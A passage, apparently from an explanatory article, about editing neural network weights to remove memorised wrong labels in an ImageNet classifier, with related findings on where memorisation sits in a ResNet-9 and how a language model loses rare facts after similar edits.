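After the curvature edit, the network gave most of the mislabelled photographs their true class, almost as often as it did for photographs it had never trained on. It had already learned the general features needed to recognise them, but the memorised labels had overridden those features. An identical network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% accuracy, so the edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

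The best edit involved just two layers, but memorisation may not be confined to them. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* describes a different test, which switched off a ResNet-9's most important neurons for a CIFAR-10 image one at a time until the model's prediction for that image changed. Memorised images needed fewer neurons switched off than typical ones, but in both cases those neurons were spread over many layers. Changing one part of the network may be enough to remove a memory that depends on layers throughout it.

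The ImageNet test suited this kind of editing because the photographs' labels were wrong and most of them probably showed ordinary objects that the network already recognised. For a correctly labelled camel-shaped teapot, the network may have no way to find the right answer without the memorised label. When Merullo and colleagues made similar edits to a language model, accuracy on common facts barely changed, but accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as the names of companies' chief executives, fell by as much as 78%. Arithmetic also got worse, although logical reasoning was largely preserved. Repeating the ImageNet edit with clean labels, and testing rare and common kinds of photograph separately, would show whether image classifiers have similar losses.
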